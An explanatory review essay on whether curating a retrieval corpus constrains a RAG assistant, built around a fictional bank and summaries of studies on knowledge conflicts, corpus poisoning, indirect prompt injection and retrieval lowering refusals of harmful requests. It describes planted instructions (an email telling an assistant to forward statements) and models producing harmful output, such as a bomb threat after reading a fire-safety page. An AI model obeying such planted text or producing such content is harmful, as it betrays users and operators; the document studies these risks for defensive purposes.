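# Can curating a retrieval corpus constrain how a deployed AI assistant behaves?

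## How a retrieval corpus reaches a model, and what constraining it would mean

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a technique in which software finds documents relevant to a question and adds them to a language model's input before the model answers. Lewis, Perez and colleagues named it in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). They were working on a weakness of models that hold all their knowledge in their parameters, the numbers set during training. Such knowledge is hard to revise, and it is hard to see where an answer came from. People can read and edit documents stored outside the model.

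Many companies now build assistants that retrieve documents from help pages, contracts or the open web. The company that deploys an assistant, its operator, often gets the model from someone else and has little say in its training, but it does choose the retrieval corpus, the set of documents from which the assistant can retrieve. Corpus curation means choosing, screening, ranking, labelling, restricting and removing those documents. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) describe the hope that if documents shape the answers, a corpus free of unsafe statements should make the assistant safer. When they began their study, they found little existing evidence for or against this.

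### One question at a bank

Larkfield, a fictional bank, has a support assistant on its website. A customer types, "What will it cost me to send 500 euros to Spain?"

Before the customer arrived, Larkfield's software had split the bank's documents into passages and indexed them. Passage size is a design choice. Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million 100-word chunks, while An and colleagues treated each paragraph as a document and got 20,464,398 documents.

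The software now matches the question against the index. One common method, BM25, scores a passage by the words it shares with the question. Another uses an encoder, a neural network that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, write the second method as

$$R(q, \mathcal{D}) = \mathrm{Top}_k\left(\{\sigma(E(q), E(D_i))\}_{i=1}^{N}\right)$$

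Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the corpus of $N$ documents, $q$ the question, $E$ the encoder and $\sigma$ a similarity score. The retriever $R$ returns the $k$ documents with the highest scores. The formula does not measure whether a passage is true, current or honestly written. Suppose $k$ is 3. Larkfield's current fee table scores 0.83, last year's fee table scores 0.81 because it is almost the same text, and a help page on account numbers scores 0.74. The page on exchange-rate margins, which the customer also needs, scores 0.71 and is not returned.

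The software then joins the three passages to the question and to a standing instruction, and the model writes its reply. An and colleagues write this step as

$$r = G(i \oplus D_k \oplus q)$$

In this formula, $r$ is the response, $G$ is the model, $D_k$ is the set of $k$ retrieved documents, and $q$ is again the question. The operator supplies the instruction $i$, which in their example includes "You should only use the following documents." The sign $\oplus$ denotes the template that joins the pieces into one text. The model's context is all the text it reads when producing one answer. Without retrieval, the formula becomes $r = G(i' \oplus q)$, where $i'$ is a different instruction.

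Only $D_k$ enters the formula, so a document that no question pulls into the top $k$ has no effect on any answer. The pieces also reach $G$ as a single run of text. NIST (2025), the United States standards agency, traces many of the security weaknesses in these applications to this design, because data and instructions share one channel and an attacker who can write to the data can insert instructions. NIST compares this to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases.

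### What the model brings with it

Larkfield controls $i$ and has a large say in $D_k$. It does not control $G$. The original system of Lewis and colleagues shows the division neatly, because it weighed each passage separately instead of joining them all together:

$$p(y|x) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p_\eta(z|x)\, p_\theta(y|x,z)$$

The probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is a sum over passages $z$. Each term multiplies the weight the retriever gives a passage by the probability that the generator produces the answer given that passage. An operator who edits the corpus changes which passages appear in the sum, but whoever trained the generator determined how it responds to them.

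Training gives a model parametric knowledge, which is information it can state without being given a document. Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8% of questions for which no retrieved document contained the answer. An and colleagues tested eleven later models on 445 harmless questions, supplying five randomly chosen paragraphs and telling each model to use only those. A model that followed the instruction should have scored zero. Phi-3-Medium answered 28.8% correctly and Llama-2-70B 21.1%, against 1.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.3% for Llama-3-8B. These are old models, and the exact figures matter less than how widely the models varied in following the same instruction. A score near zero does not mean that a model has lost its parametric knowledge. An and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B, which followed the instruction most closely in this test, still added material from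 its training when it had relevant documents and answered rather than refused.

Deleting Larkfield's fee table may therefore not stop the assistant from quoting a fee. The model was probably trained on text about transfer charges at hundreds of other banks, and may give a typical one.

Training also gives a model dispositions, such as refusing certain requests or obeying certain kinds of text. Developers publish the dispositions they aim for. Under the *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025), the model should obey users and developers except where an instruction falls into specific categories that require refusal or a safe alternative. Each instruction also has an authority level, which determines which instruction applies in a conflict (OpenAI, 2026). *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) covers retrieved text directly. In it, Anthropic classes documents, search results and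 tool outputs as "conversational inputs" and asks its Claude models to treat any instructions inside them as information, not as commands. Both documents describe what the developers want, and testing is needed to find out whether the models comply.

The better a developer trains this disposition, the less an operator can command the model through documents. Suppose Larkfield's compliance team doesn't want the assistant to discuss other banks' mortgage rates. If the team writes that rule into the instruction $i$, a model like Claude should generally follow it without asking why. Anthropic gives the example of an airline that tells its assistant not to discuss the weather. If the team instead puts the rule in a policy document and adds that to the corpus, the model receives the same sentence as information. It may take the rule into account, but the rule no longer has the authority of an instruction.

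### Where an operator can curate

Larkfield has six places at which to intervene.

| Curation point | What it changes | At Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| Source selection | The collections that feed $\mathcal{D}$ | The bank indexes its fee schedules and help pages but not its customer forum |
| Screening on entry | The individual documents that $\mathcal{D}$ accepts | A document filter, an automatic check, rejects a PDF with hidden text |
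| Access rights | The part of $\mathcal{D}$ that one person's question can reach | A customer's search covers that customer's statements and nobody else's |
| Ranking | The order of the matches, and so $D_k$ | Current fee tables get a bonus over expired ones |
| Labels | The text that $\oplus$ puts around each passage | A provenance tag marks the fee table as official and gives its date |
| Removal | What stays in $\mathcal{D}$ | Staff delete last year's fee table |

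Either ranking or removal would have solved the problem of the two fee tables. Ranking is less drastic because the old table stays available to a customer disputing last year's charge. Tran and colleagues describe a similar method, RAGRank, which builds a source's authority into its retrieval score.

Removing a document from a corpus can be difficult. Tran and colleagues cite a demonstration on Microsoft's Copilot for Microsoft 365 in which a retrieval workflow exposed content from a supposedly deleted confidential document. An operator also has to know which document to remove, and there are now methods for tracing a bad answer back to the passages responsible.

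Researchers have published far more on corrupting a retrieval corpus than on controlling what enters it. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 135 works published between May 2020 and April 2026. Of the 64 works mainly about attacks, 42 study attacks that begin by tampering with stored content before retrieval. Of the 56 mainly about defences, four study defences that act at that stage, either by checking what is admitted and where it came from or by tracing bad answers back to stored passages. These counts of papers don't measure how often such attacks or defences occur in practice.

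### Who else can write to it

The table rests on an unstated assumption that Larkfield decides what goes into the corpus. That is roughly true of a closed corpus, where staff write or at least approve the documents, but not once the assistant searches the open web. Tran and colleagues describe a realistic attacker there as "insert-only", meaning someone who cannot read the corpus or delete from it but can edit a public page that it draws on. Email is even more exposed, since anyone who knows the address can add a document.

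The newest of these stores is the saved memory of an agent, a model that can act through tools, for example by searching, sending email or running code. An agent may save notes in one session and retrieve them in another. It writes some of this memory itself, often with no staff member watching. Xu and colleagues treat the memory as a kind of corpus and list several attacks that plant records in it to affect later plans and actions.

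In Fortune (2025), George Chalhoub of University College London said that prompt injection, the planting of instructions in what a model reads, "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions". Older web browsers treat every page as untrusted by default, but a browser with a built-in agent lets the page influence what happens next. One remedy is to restrict what the model can read. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode can limit web browsing or switch it off, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection*. Switching it off is the bluntest form of source selection, and it leaves the user without web browsing.

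### What a corpus might constrain, and how tightly

A retrieval corpus might constrain what an assistant asserts, what it refuses or what it does. Evidence about one does not carry over to the others.

Documents are naturally suited to supplying the facts a model asserts. For example, Larkfield sets the fee for a transfer to Spain and may change it next month, and the model has no better source for it than the fee table.

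Refusal is more complicated because it covers two behaviours. An assistant may decline to explain how to launder money because it was trained to refuse such requests. It may also decline to quote a fee because it finds none in the documents, which an operator can cause by leaving the fee out. Even this second kind of refusal depends on the model. When An and colleagues gave models passages containing the answers to harmless questions, Gemma-7B still refused 22.2% of the time, often wrongly treating the passages as irrelevant, while Llama-2-7B refused 0.2% of the time.

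An assistant's actions depend heavily on software outside the model and the corpus. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends that application code check every tool call against the user's authorization, and that a person approve every payment. If Larkfield's assistant has no payment tool, it cannot send money whatever it reads, so the bank should not credit its choice of documents for that limit.

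A constraint on a behaviour $b$ can also be strong or weak. Both can be defined using $P(b \mid q, \mathcal{D})$, the probability of $b$ when the assistant receives question $q$ and has corpus $\mathcal{D}$. A strong constraint makes the behaviour impossible, so this probability is zero for every question anyone might ask. A weak constraint only makes the behaviour less likely, so the average probability across the questions people do ask is lower than it would be with some other corpus.

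A corpus can impose strong but narrow constraints. If access rights keep another customer's balance out of $D_k$, and that balance was not in the model's training data, the assistant cannot disclose it except by a lucky guess. Keeping general knowledge about transfer fees out of $D_k$ offers no such guarantee, as the test with random paragraphs showed.

Experiments cannot prove that a strong constraint holds, although a single counterexample can refute it. If a behaviour never appears in $n$ independent trials, the usual 95% upper limit on its true rate is about $3/n$. After 445 questions without a failure, the true rate could therefore still be 0.7%, which would mean several hundred failures a day at 100,000 questions a day. The limit also applies only to questions like those tested, and an attacker looks for different ones.

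### Changing one thing at a time

Researchers can distinguish the influence of the corpus from that of training by changing only the documents, then only the model.

Lewis and colleagues ran the first comparison in 2020. They listed 82 world leadership positions whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked their system who held each one, using a copy of Wikipedia from each date. The system named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 copy, and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 copy. When the dates did not match, accuracy fell to 12% for the 2016 leaders and 4% for the 2018 leaders. They did not retrain the model between runs. This is good evidence that the corpus can control what a model asserts, though only for short factual questions and a small model of 400 million parameters. The constraint is also weak in the sense above, because about three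 in ten answers were wrong even when the dates matched.

The second comparison comes from tests by An and colleagues. On the 445 questions whose answers were in the retrieved passages, accuracy ranged from 42.5% for Gemma-7B to 77.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Every model used the same retriever and corpus, so that gap comes from the models.

### With and without an attacker

The results of both comparisons can depend on who has been writing to the corpus. In the simplest case, no attacker has planted anything and the documents are what the operator believes them to be, though the user may still ask for something harmful. An and colleagues chose this case because most earlier work on the safety of RAG had assumed hostile documents.

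Corpus poisoning means planting documents in a retrieval corpus so that chosen questions get the answers an attacker wants. At Larkfield, someone might post a false number for the fraud hotline on a forum that the bank indexes. For the attack to work, the post has to rank among the top $k$ results when a customer asks for the hotline, and the model has to give the false number in its answer.

Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in content an assistant will read, so that it obeys them instead of its user or operator. For example, a stranger might send a customer an email containing instructions for the assistant to forward account statements. NIST points out that the victim is often the user, who in this example only asked for help with an inbox.

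The literature does not always distinguish poisoning from indirect prompt injection. NIST lists knowledge-base poisoning as a technique of indirect prompt injection, while Tran and colleagues separate the two by whether the planted text serves as misleading evidence or carries instructions. The distinction is useful for judging curation because the attacks exploit different model behaviors. Injection depends on the model following instructions in retrieved text, which developers try to train out. Poisoning exploits the model's reliance on retrieved text as fact, which Larkfield wants when the fee table changes. A model that never followed a retrieved instruction could therefore still give out the false hotline number.

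## Experiments in which a document contradicts the model's training

Suppose Larkfield's fee table gives 4 euros for a transfer to Spain, but without the table the model would answer 15 because its training text covered fees at other banks. This is a knowledge conflict, in which a retrieved document contradicts the model's parametric knowledge. Researchers create such conflicts because when a document agrees with the model's training, they cannot tell from the answer which of the two produced it.

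The basic experiment is simple. Researchers ask a question with no document and record the answer. They then put a passage that supports a different answer into the context and ask again. They usually hand over the passage directly instead of running a search, so the results describe the model and not the retriever. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, summarise the outcome as a memorization ratio:

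$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of second replies that repeat the original answer, and $p_s$ is the share that give the passage's answer. If 20 replies in 100 repeat the original, 50 follow the passage and 30 give another answer, the ratio is 20/70, or 29%. The ratio excludes those last 30 replies, so it can be low even if the model did not usually follow the passage.

### Why the early results disagreed

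Longpre and colleagues created conflicts by swapping names in passages. In one example, they replaced Germany with Taiwan in a passage about the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917, then asked whom the United States fought in the First World War. The model still answered Germany. Two years later, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, found that models accepted most of the contradictions they were shown. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, reports that models ignored 47% of passages in the first study and followed 96% in the second.

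Both numbers come from a wide range of results. Longpre and colleagues' model kept its original answer up to 20% of the time after training on one set of questions, and up to 75% after training on another. The 96% is for ChatGPT on PopQA, a set of questions about people, films, books and similar subjects. Given only two passages that contradicted its answer, ChatGPT kept that answer 3.7% of the time, GPT-4 8.9% and PaLM2 15.8%. Vicuna-7B, a small model, kept its answer 44.9% of the time on yes-or-no questions that needed several steps of reasoning.

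Xie and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the quality of the passages. Swapping a name leaves traces of the truth, so a passage might call London the American capital and then mention the Washington Monument. They had ChatGPT write each false passage from scratch so that every detail supported the false answer. They then tested both kinds of passage on the same models, which is better evidence than comparing two papers that used different models. The models tended to keep their original answers when given the swapped passages and to give the false answers when given the new ones.

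Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, found the same effect in 31 open models. Replacing a single false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens (words or pieces of words) raised the probability of the passage's answer in every model, by a median of 0.19. But persuasion cannot fully explain the results, because inserting a paragraph about plant cells between the false sentence and the question raised the rate at which one model, Pythia-2.8B, followed the sentence from 29% to 93%. The same insertion often had the opposite effect on models from other families. Rewording the question alone changed how often a model gave its trained answer by as much as 95 percentage points. Some small models also appeared to defer to the document when they had not learned an answer in training. Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, for example, could not name the author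 of any book in the test.

Training can change how readily a model follows a document. When Longpre and colleagues added passages with swapped names to their model's training data, its memorization ratio fell from 27.1% to 1.9% on questions whose answers also appeared in the training set. Fouilhé and colleagues found that the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant made Qwen3 models give their trained answers 12.7 points less often, but made Ministral-3 Instruct models give them 20.9 points more often. An operator therefore gets a model whose training has already partly set how readily it follows documents. Models also follow passages with crudely swapped names more readily than they used to. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026), Qwen3-8B rated the passage's answer as more likely than its own in 88% of 400 conflicts built with Longpre and colleagues' method.

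### Telling wrong documents from right ones

Larkfield wants its assistant to follow the fee table unless the table contains an error, such as a fee of 400 euros instead of 4. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested how models respond to both correct and incorrect documents, using 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and news. It altered the answer in each document by amounts ranging from slight to absurd. When the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o followed the document in 60.8% of cases and Claude Opus in 31.3%. When the document was right and the model was wrong, GPT-4o followed the document in 90.3% of cases and Claude Opus in 90.1%, so Claude Opus's lower error rate did not come from a general distrust of documents. Newer models have since replaced both, so these percentages do not describe current models.

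The models resisted large errors more than small ones. Without a document, GPT-4o gave 20 milligrams as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation. It accepted a document that gave 45 and rejected one that gave 300. By that pattern, a model is more likely to reject a 400-euro fee than last year's 5-euro fee, although an outdated fee is probably the more common mistake in a bank's corpus. Models also followed documents less when they had assigned a high probability to the answer they gave without one.

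When a model's training had covered little about a question, its answer depended mostly on the document. GPT-4o answered 8.8% of news questions from March 2024 correctly without a document and 97.1% with a correct one. Questions about Larkfield's fees are more like these news questions than like questions about capital cities, because the model probably never learned the fees.

A retriever usually returns several passages, and these may disagree. Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4 one passage that agreed with its trained answer and one that contradicted it, and it kept its answer 65.4% of the time. When two passages contradicted its answer and one agreed, it still kept the answer 50.3% of the time. Passage order strongly affected some models, such as Llama2-7B, which kept its answer 33.3% of the time when the agreeing passage came first and 82.8% when the contradicting one did. Removing old documents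 and ranking passages are therefore more important for an operator than the single-passage results suggest, because one old document that matches the model's training can undo much of the effect of a correct new one.

Adding documents can also make a model follow correct documents less often. When Wu and colleagues added four similar documents to each question, the rate at which GPT-4o followed the wrong document fell from 58.2% to 38.3%, but the rate at which Claude Opus followed correct documents also fell, from 90.1% to 77.8%.

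### The same false sentence in different situations

Jeripity Venkata, an independent researcher, tested newer models in May 2026. The study used 450 facts from PopQA, divided by Wikipedia page views into obscure, middling and famous groups of 150. For each fact, a program produced a false sentence by replacing the correct name with another of the same type, such as a different film director. Five models received the questions in several forms, in a total of 9,970 calls.

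The study distinguishes three situations, which Jeripity Venkata calls regimes. In the first, the model sees a false sentence and then the question. In the second, its own answer is already in the conversation when the false sentence arrives. In the third, the model receives an instruction about which source to use. Jeripity Venkata argues that earlier studies seemed to contradict one another because they mixed these situations.

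Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed a single false sentence presented on its own 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. When the conversation already contained the model's own answer as an earlier reply and the user then said that a new source disagreed, the rates fell to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5. Gemini's rate hardly changed, at 96.0%. DeepSeek V3's fell to 53.4%, though about a quarter of its replies gave neither its earlier answer nor the false one. When the user only reminded the model of its earlier answer in the same message as the false sentence, GPT-5.5 still followed the sentence 98.2% of the time.

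Most retrieval systems search before the model answers, so a customer's first question usually resembles the case where the model is shown a lone false sentence. The lower rates are more relevant when an assistant has already answered and then retrieves something new.

The paper uses two films as examples. Christopher Nolan directed *The Dark Knight*, which almost any model can answer unaided. Gus Trikonis directed *Supercock*, which far fewer people have looked up. A false sentence might name David Nutter as the director of either film. The table shows how often two of the models followed such sentences for famous and obscure facts in general.

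| What the model receives | Claude Sonnet 4.6, famous | Claude Sonnet 4.6, obscure | Llama 4 Maverick, famous | Llama 4 Maverick, obscure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The false sentence, then the question | 98.7% | 100% | 72.0% | 94.7% |
| A reminder of its own answer in the same message | 91.3% | 98.0% | 52.7% | 82.0% |
| Its own answer as an earlier reply | 71.7% | 95.3% | 53.8% | 84.6% |
| An instruction to use only the document | 91% or more | 91% or more | 91% or more | 91% or more |
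| An instruction to use its own knowledge | 0% | 11.8% | 27.3% | 55.9% |

With the false sentence alone, Claude would almost certainly name Nutter for both films. Once it had already named Nolan, it would be noticeably more likely to stand by that answer than by Trikonis. GPT-5.5 showed a similar gap after committing itself, following 71.0% of false sentences about famous facts and 94.6% about obscure ones. (The paper's discussion of safety mistakenly gives the second figure for famous facts.)

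The instruction to use the model's own knowledge, which included a warning that the document might contain errors, had the largest effect. It cut the rate at which models followed the document to 6.1% for GPT-5.5, 7.6% for Claude, 11.8% for Gemini, 50.6% for Llama and 70.8% for DeepSeek. In the notation of the previous section, changing the instruction $i$ reversed the influence of the retrieved documents $D_k$ without changing $D_k$. An operator controls both the instruction and the documents, but curation changes only the documents.

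These last results come from 100 facts per model. Claude's 0% covers only 33 famous facts, so its true rate for such facts could be as high as about 9%. Across all groups, Claude gave 5 false answers in 100 replies, but the paper reports an overall rate of 7.6%, which is 5 out of 66. That rate apparently leaves out 34 replies that gave neither the false answer nor the trained one. The instruction usually stopped Claude from repeating the false sentence, but it did not reliably bring back the trained answer.

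The facts were obscure, and the models often did not know them. Without a document, GPT-5.5 answered 62.0% of the questions correctly and DeepSeek 39.6%. But ignorance does not explain the strongest models' results, because they also followed the false sentence on questions they had answered correctly without a document. GPT-5.5 did so on 98.2% of 279 such questions, and Claude on 93.2% of 234, even though the message containing the false sentence also reminded them of their correct answers.

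A more serious limitation is that each document was one blunt sentence in the user's message, with nothing to indicate that software had retrieved it. The model may have treated it as a statement by the user. It might respond differently to a long fee table from a search index or to a passage labeled with its source.

### When only the document should count

Many operators instruct an assistant to answer only from the documents. Jeripity Venkata's version of that instruction worked almost perfectly. In every reply that gave one of the two competing answers, the model gave the document's rather than the one from its training. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) got a less reassuring result in *Task Matters*.

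Researchers gave models five kinds of task: copying a sentence out of a passage, answering from the passage alone, answering from their own knowledge alone, reporting both views, and answering from two conflicting passages as an ordinary RAG system would. The passage either agreed with the model's trained answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. For example, one plausible passage attributed the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to the planet's gravity, and an absurd one attributed them to a dance party.

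When GPT-5.2 had to answer from the passage alone, it scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with passages that agreed with its parametric knowledge. That knowledge was influencing answers that should have come entirely from the passage. Passages also influenced answers when GPT-5.2 had to ignore them. It scored 89.2% if the passage agreed with its knowledge, 33.7% if the passage contradicted it plausibly and 71.8% if the passage was absurd. Conflict between the passage and the model's knowledge made little difference to copying.

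The questions Sun and colleagues used probably explain much of the difference from Jeripity Venkata's results. They kept only questions on which a model took the same side under several wordings, so every conflict was with an answer the model held consistently. The model also had to write an explanation before choosing among four options, which gave its own knowledge more chance to affect the choice. And a model is more likely to reject an absurd story about a dance party than the wrong name of a film director. But the plausible contradictions came from questions with more than one defensible answer, so the score of 33.7% partly reflects GPT-5.2 moving between reasonable positions rather than giving up established facts.

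The same leakage appeared when Sun and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade other models' answers. GPT-4o was only supposed to compare each answer with a reference. But when a model faithfully repeated a passage that recommended motor oil for toothache, GPT-4o marked the answer wrong because the advice was harmful.

For Larkfield, an instruction to use only the documents should work well for ordinary fees but less well for a policy that looks strange. If the bank charged more for small transfers than for large ones, the assistant might wrongly change the fees in its answer. Sun and colleagues found that repeating a passage made models more likely to follow it, by about as much as adding an explanation did, or more. An operator could use repetition to reinforce an unusual rule, but accidental duplicates of an old document would also make the assistant more likely to follow it.

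### What happens inside the model

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer contains many attention heads, small components that carry information from one position in the text to another. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) traced conflicts between the prompt and the model's training through these heads in older models such as GPT-2 XL. They told a model that the capital of France is Rome, asked it for the capital, and disabled parts of the model to see how the probability of each answer changed.

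The early layers built up information about the words in the statement and the question. The model then carried the question's content to the final position, where it would produce its answer. In the later layers, what Jin and colleagues call memory heads retrieved "Paris", which the model had learned to associate with France in training, while context heads copied "Rome" from the context. Across eight models, removing context heads raised the share of answers that matched training from 49.7% to 93.7%, and removing memory heads raised the share that matched the context from 50.3% to 88.8%. This is strong evidence that these heads affect which answer the model gives, at least for short questions about capitals.

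The division between types of attention head is less stable than their names suggest. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) ranked Gemma-2b's context heads by their influence when the false claim was a single sentence. Two of the top four had the opposite effect when the claim came in a fluent paragraph. Interventions that worked individually could also interfere with one another. The probability of the correct answer was 0.03 in the unmodified model, 0.24 with the three best interventions together, and only 0.14 with the ten best.

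Researchers still use the two categories, and *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) applies them to models before and after instruction training. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) attributes a simpler account to Minder and colleagues, who found a single direction in one layer's internal numbers that controls how sensitive the model is to context. Either account fits the leakage in Sun and colleagues' tests, because adding a document strengthens one answer without deleting the other from the model. An operator who rents a model over the internet generally cannot adjust its heads or this direction, and has to rely on documents and instructions.

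### When deference is desirable

A high rate of following documents is good if the documents are right and bad if they are wrong. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) treats the choice between document and model as a problem in probability, starting from how often documents are right in a particular deployment. If exactly one of the two answers is correct, the odds in favour of the document are

$$\frac{P(\text{document right} \mid e)}{P(\text{model right} \mid e)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{P(e \mid \text{document right})}{P(e \mid \text{model right})}$$

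where $\pi$ is the share of such conflicts in which the document is right, and $e$ is whatever evidence the case offers, such as an oddly high fee. Suppose the evidence favours the model's answer by 10 to 1. If Larkfield's staff check their documents so well that $\pi$ is 0.99, the odds are still 9.9 to 1 in favour of the document. On the open web, with $\pi$ at 0.6, they are about 7 to 1 against it.

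Curation raises $\pi$. The experiments suggest that how readily a model follows a document depends largely on its training and instructions, and that following documents readily is safer when the documents are better. A model that does so is also more likely to follow a false document that an attacker gets into the corpus.

Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that text retrieved for real claims rarely conflicts with a model's knowledge, and that artificial tests exaggerate how often models reject a document. The experiments therefore estimate what happens once a conflict exists, but Larkfield cannot use them to predict how many conflicts it will have. Augenstein's group also found that documents changed models' answers about fixed facts more easily than their answers about facts that change over time.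 This is a drawback for operators, who often add retrieval because facts change. Jeripity Venkata found no similar effect when measuring change by the frequency of Wikidata edits, but that test mostly covered stable facts about films and books.

### Assertions, refusals and actions

These experiments give an operator good reason to be confident that a single document can usually change a current model's short factual assertions, even when the model could have answered correctly without it. This is still a weak constraint in the sense defined earlier, since no model followed the document in every condition.

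The design cannot measure refusal. Its questions are harmless, and a reply counts as following the document, keeping the trained answer or doing neither, so a refusal would be grouped with hedges and wrong names. Refusing also differs from holding a belief that a document can contradict. A model may have learned how money laundering works and still decline to explain it, and a document describing the method would not conflict with what the model learned.

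The models also had no way to act. They only named film directors and capital cities. If Larkfield's assistant repeats a false account number from a document, it makes a wrong assertion. These experiments did not test whether a model would also act on such an error, for example by sending money to that account.

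## Experiments with harmful requests and clean documents

Suppose a customer asks Larkfield's assistant how to split up cash deposits so that the bank won't report them. The model's developer probably trained it to refuse. The software retrieves a help page on why banks report large deposits, because the page matches the question, but nothing in Larkfield's corpus explains how to avoid the reporting.

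Several groups have given models harmful requests together with documents that nobody had tampered with, and compared the answers with those the same models gave without documents. Adding the documents made most of the models less safe, so a clean corpus does not by itself make an assistant safe.

### Harmful questions with Wikipedia passages

An and colleagues asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, once with no documents and once with the five Wikipedia paragraphs that best matched each question. Llama Guard 2, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, judged the answers. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without documents and to 9.2% with them. Eight of the eleven models behaved markedly differently in the two settings. Instructing a model to use only the paragraphs, rather than letting it add its own knowledge, made almost no difference.

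Some of the paragraphs were harmful, because Wikipedia describes famous malware in some detail. An and colleagues had two models screen the paragraphs and found harmful answers in 5.3% of the sets of five. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 31.5% of the time with those sets, but still did so 7.9% of the time with the others. Removing every harmful paragraph would therefore have lowered its overall rate only from 9.2% to about 7.9%. GPT-4o's rate rose from 3.6% without documents to 11.4% with harmless ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%.

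An and colleagues read a sample of the harmful answers and describe two ways that harmless paragraphs led to them. Sometimes a model repurposed the material, for example by turning a paragraph about police tracking vehicles with GPS into advice on evading pursuit. In other cases it added harmful information from its training, despite instructions to use only the documents. They suspect that safety training mostly covers direct questions, that models treat a request to summarise sources as a different task, and that once a model starts answering, it draws on whatever it learned in training. They did not test this directly, but they found that a single paragraph could change a model's behaviour and that longer contexts made unsafe answers more likely.

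The models all date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages don't describe current products. Some of the "harmless" paragraphs behind the 7.9% may also have contained part of an answer, because a paragraph counted as harmful only if both screening models flagged it.

Retrieval did make one kind of misuse harder. An and colleagues optimised strings of text that got Llama-3-8B to answer harmful questions when it had no documents. Most of these strings stopped working once the prompt also contained retrieved paragraphs.

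### Agents that search for themselves

An and colleagues' software always searched, without letting the model decide. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) built agents that could decide whether to search. The agents used GPT-4o-mini and four open models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. One agent searched Wikipedia and two searched the open web.

One of their tests used SafeArena, a set of 250 harmful tasks such as spreading misinformation or committing cybercrime. Without retrieval, the five models refused 84% of these tasks on average. As Wikipedia agents they refused 63%, and as web agents about 60%. Yu and colleagues then added safety prompts telling the agent to consider ethical and legal concerns before searching and to check its answer afterwards. Average refusals rose to 72% for the Wikipedia agents and to between 70% and 75% for the web agents, recovering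 roughly half of the loss. The effect varied by model. With one of the web agents, the prompts raised Gemma's refusals from 61% to 79% but left Mistral's at about 55%.

One of the largest drops in refusals came from a set-up that resembles a company's document search. LLaMA3.2-3B refused 82% of SafeArena tasks without retrieval, but only 36% when it drew on a Wikipedia index that matched passages by meaning. A version of the model whose refusal mechanism other developers had disabled refused more often, at 54%. The ordinary search agents, by contrast, refused harmful requests at least as often as the disabled versions of the same models.

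A fall in refusals overstates the rise in harm, because a model that doesn't refuse may still not help. On XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe prompts, LLaMA's refusals fell from 98% to 86% when it became a Wikipedia agent, but its safety score fell only from 4.96 to 4.81 out of 5. Refusals also fell less in larger models. On SafeArena, they fell from 82% to 24% for the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and from 91% to 70% for the 27-billion-parameter version.

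Yu and colleagues also tested Operator, a commercial OpenAI agent with a web browser. It refused 79% of the XSTest prompts, compared with 97% for a model without tools. The two systems differ in much more than retrieval, so this is weak evidence about the effect of documents.

### Pages that argue against the request

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, used their AgentReveal framework to test whether an operator could do better by choosing documents that warn against misuse. They took 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and collected 1,405 real web pages on the same subjects into a dataset called HarmURLBench. For each request they looked for five pages, ranging from one that opposed the behaviour to one that enabled it. Eight open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters then fetched the pages and answered. GPT-4o scored each answer from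 1, a full refusal, to 5, full compliance.

The average score was 1.80 without a page and 2.91 with a page that enabled the behaviour. With a page that argued against the behaviour, the average was 2.25, which is 25% higher than with no page. Nawal and colleagues call this the Safe Source Paradox. In one case, Qwen2.5-14B refused to write a bomb threat, but it wrote one after fetching a fire-safety page about evacuating a building in response to such a threat.

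The 25% is a rise in the average score, not in the number of harmful answers. The rise was statistically reliable in five of the eight models. For four models, the gap between the averages exceeds the upper end of the paper's 95% interval for that gap, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

Nawal and colleagues checked where the harmful material came from, using 54 cases in two Qwen models where an opposing page had raised the score. GPT-4o scored the pages at about 2 and the answers at more than 4. Around 90% of the three-word sequences in the answers did not appear in the page. A paraphrase would also produce new sequences, so the pages' low scores are better evidence that the models supplied the harmful content.

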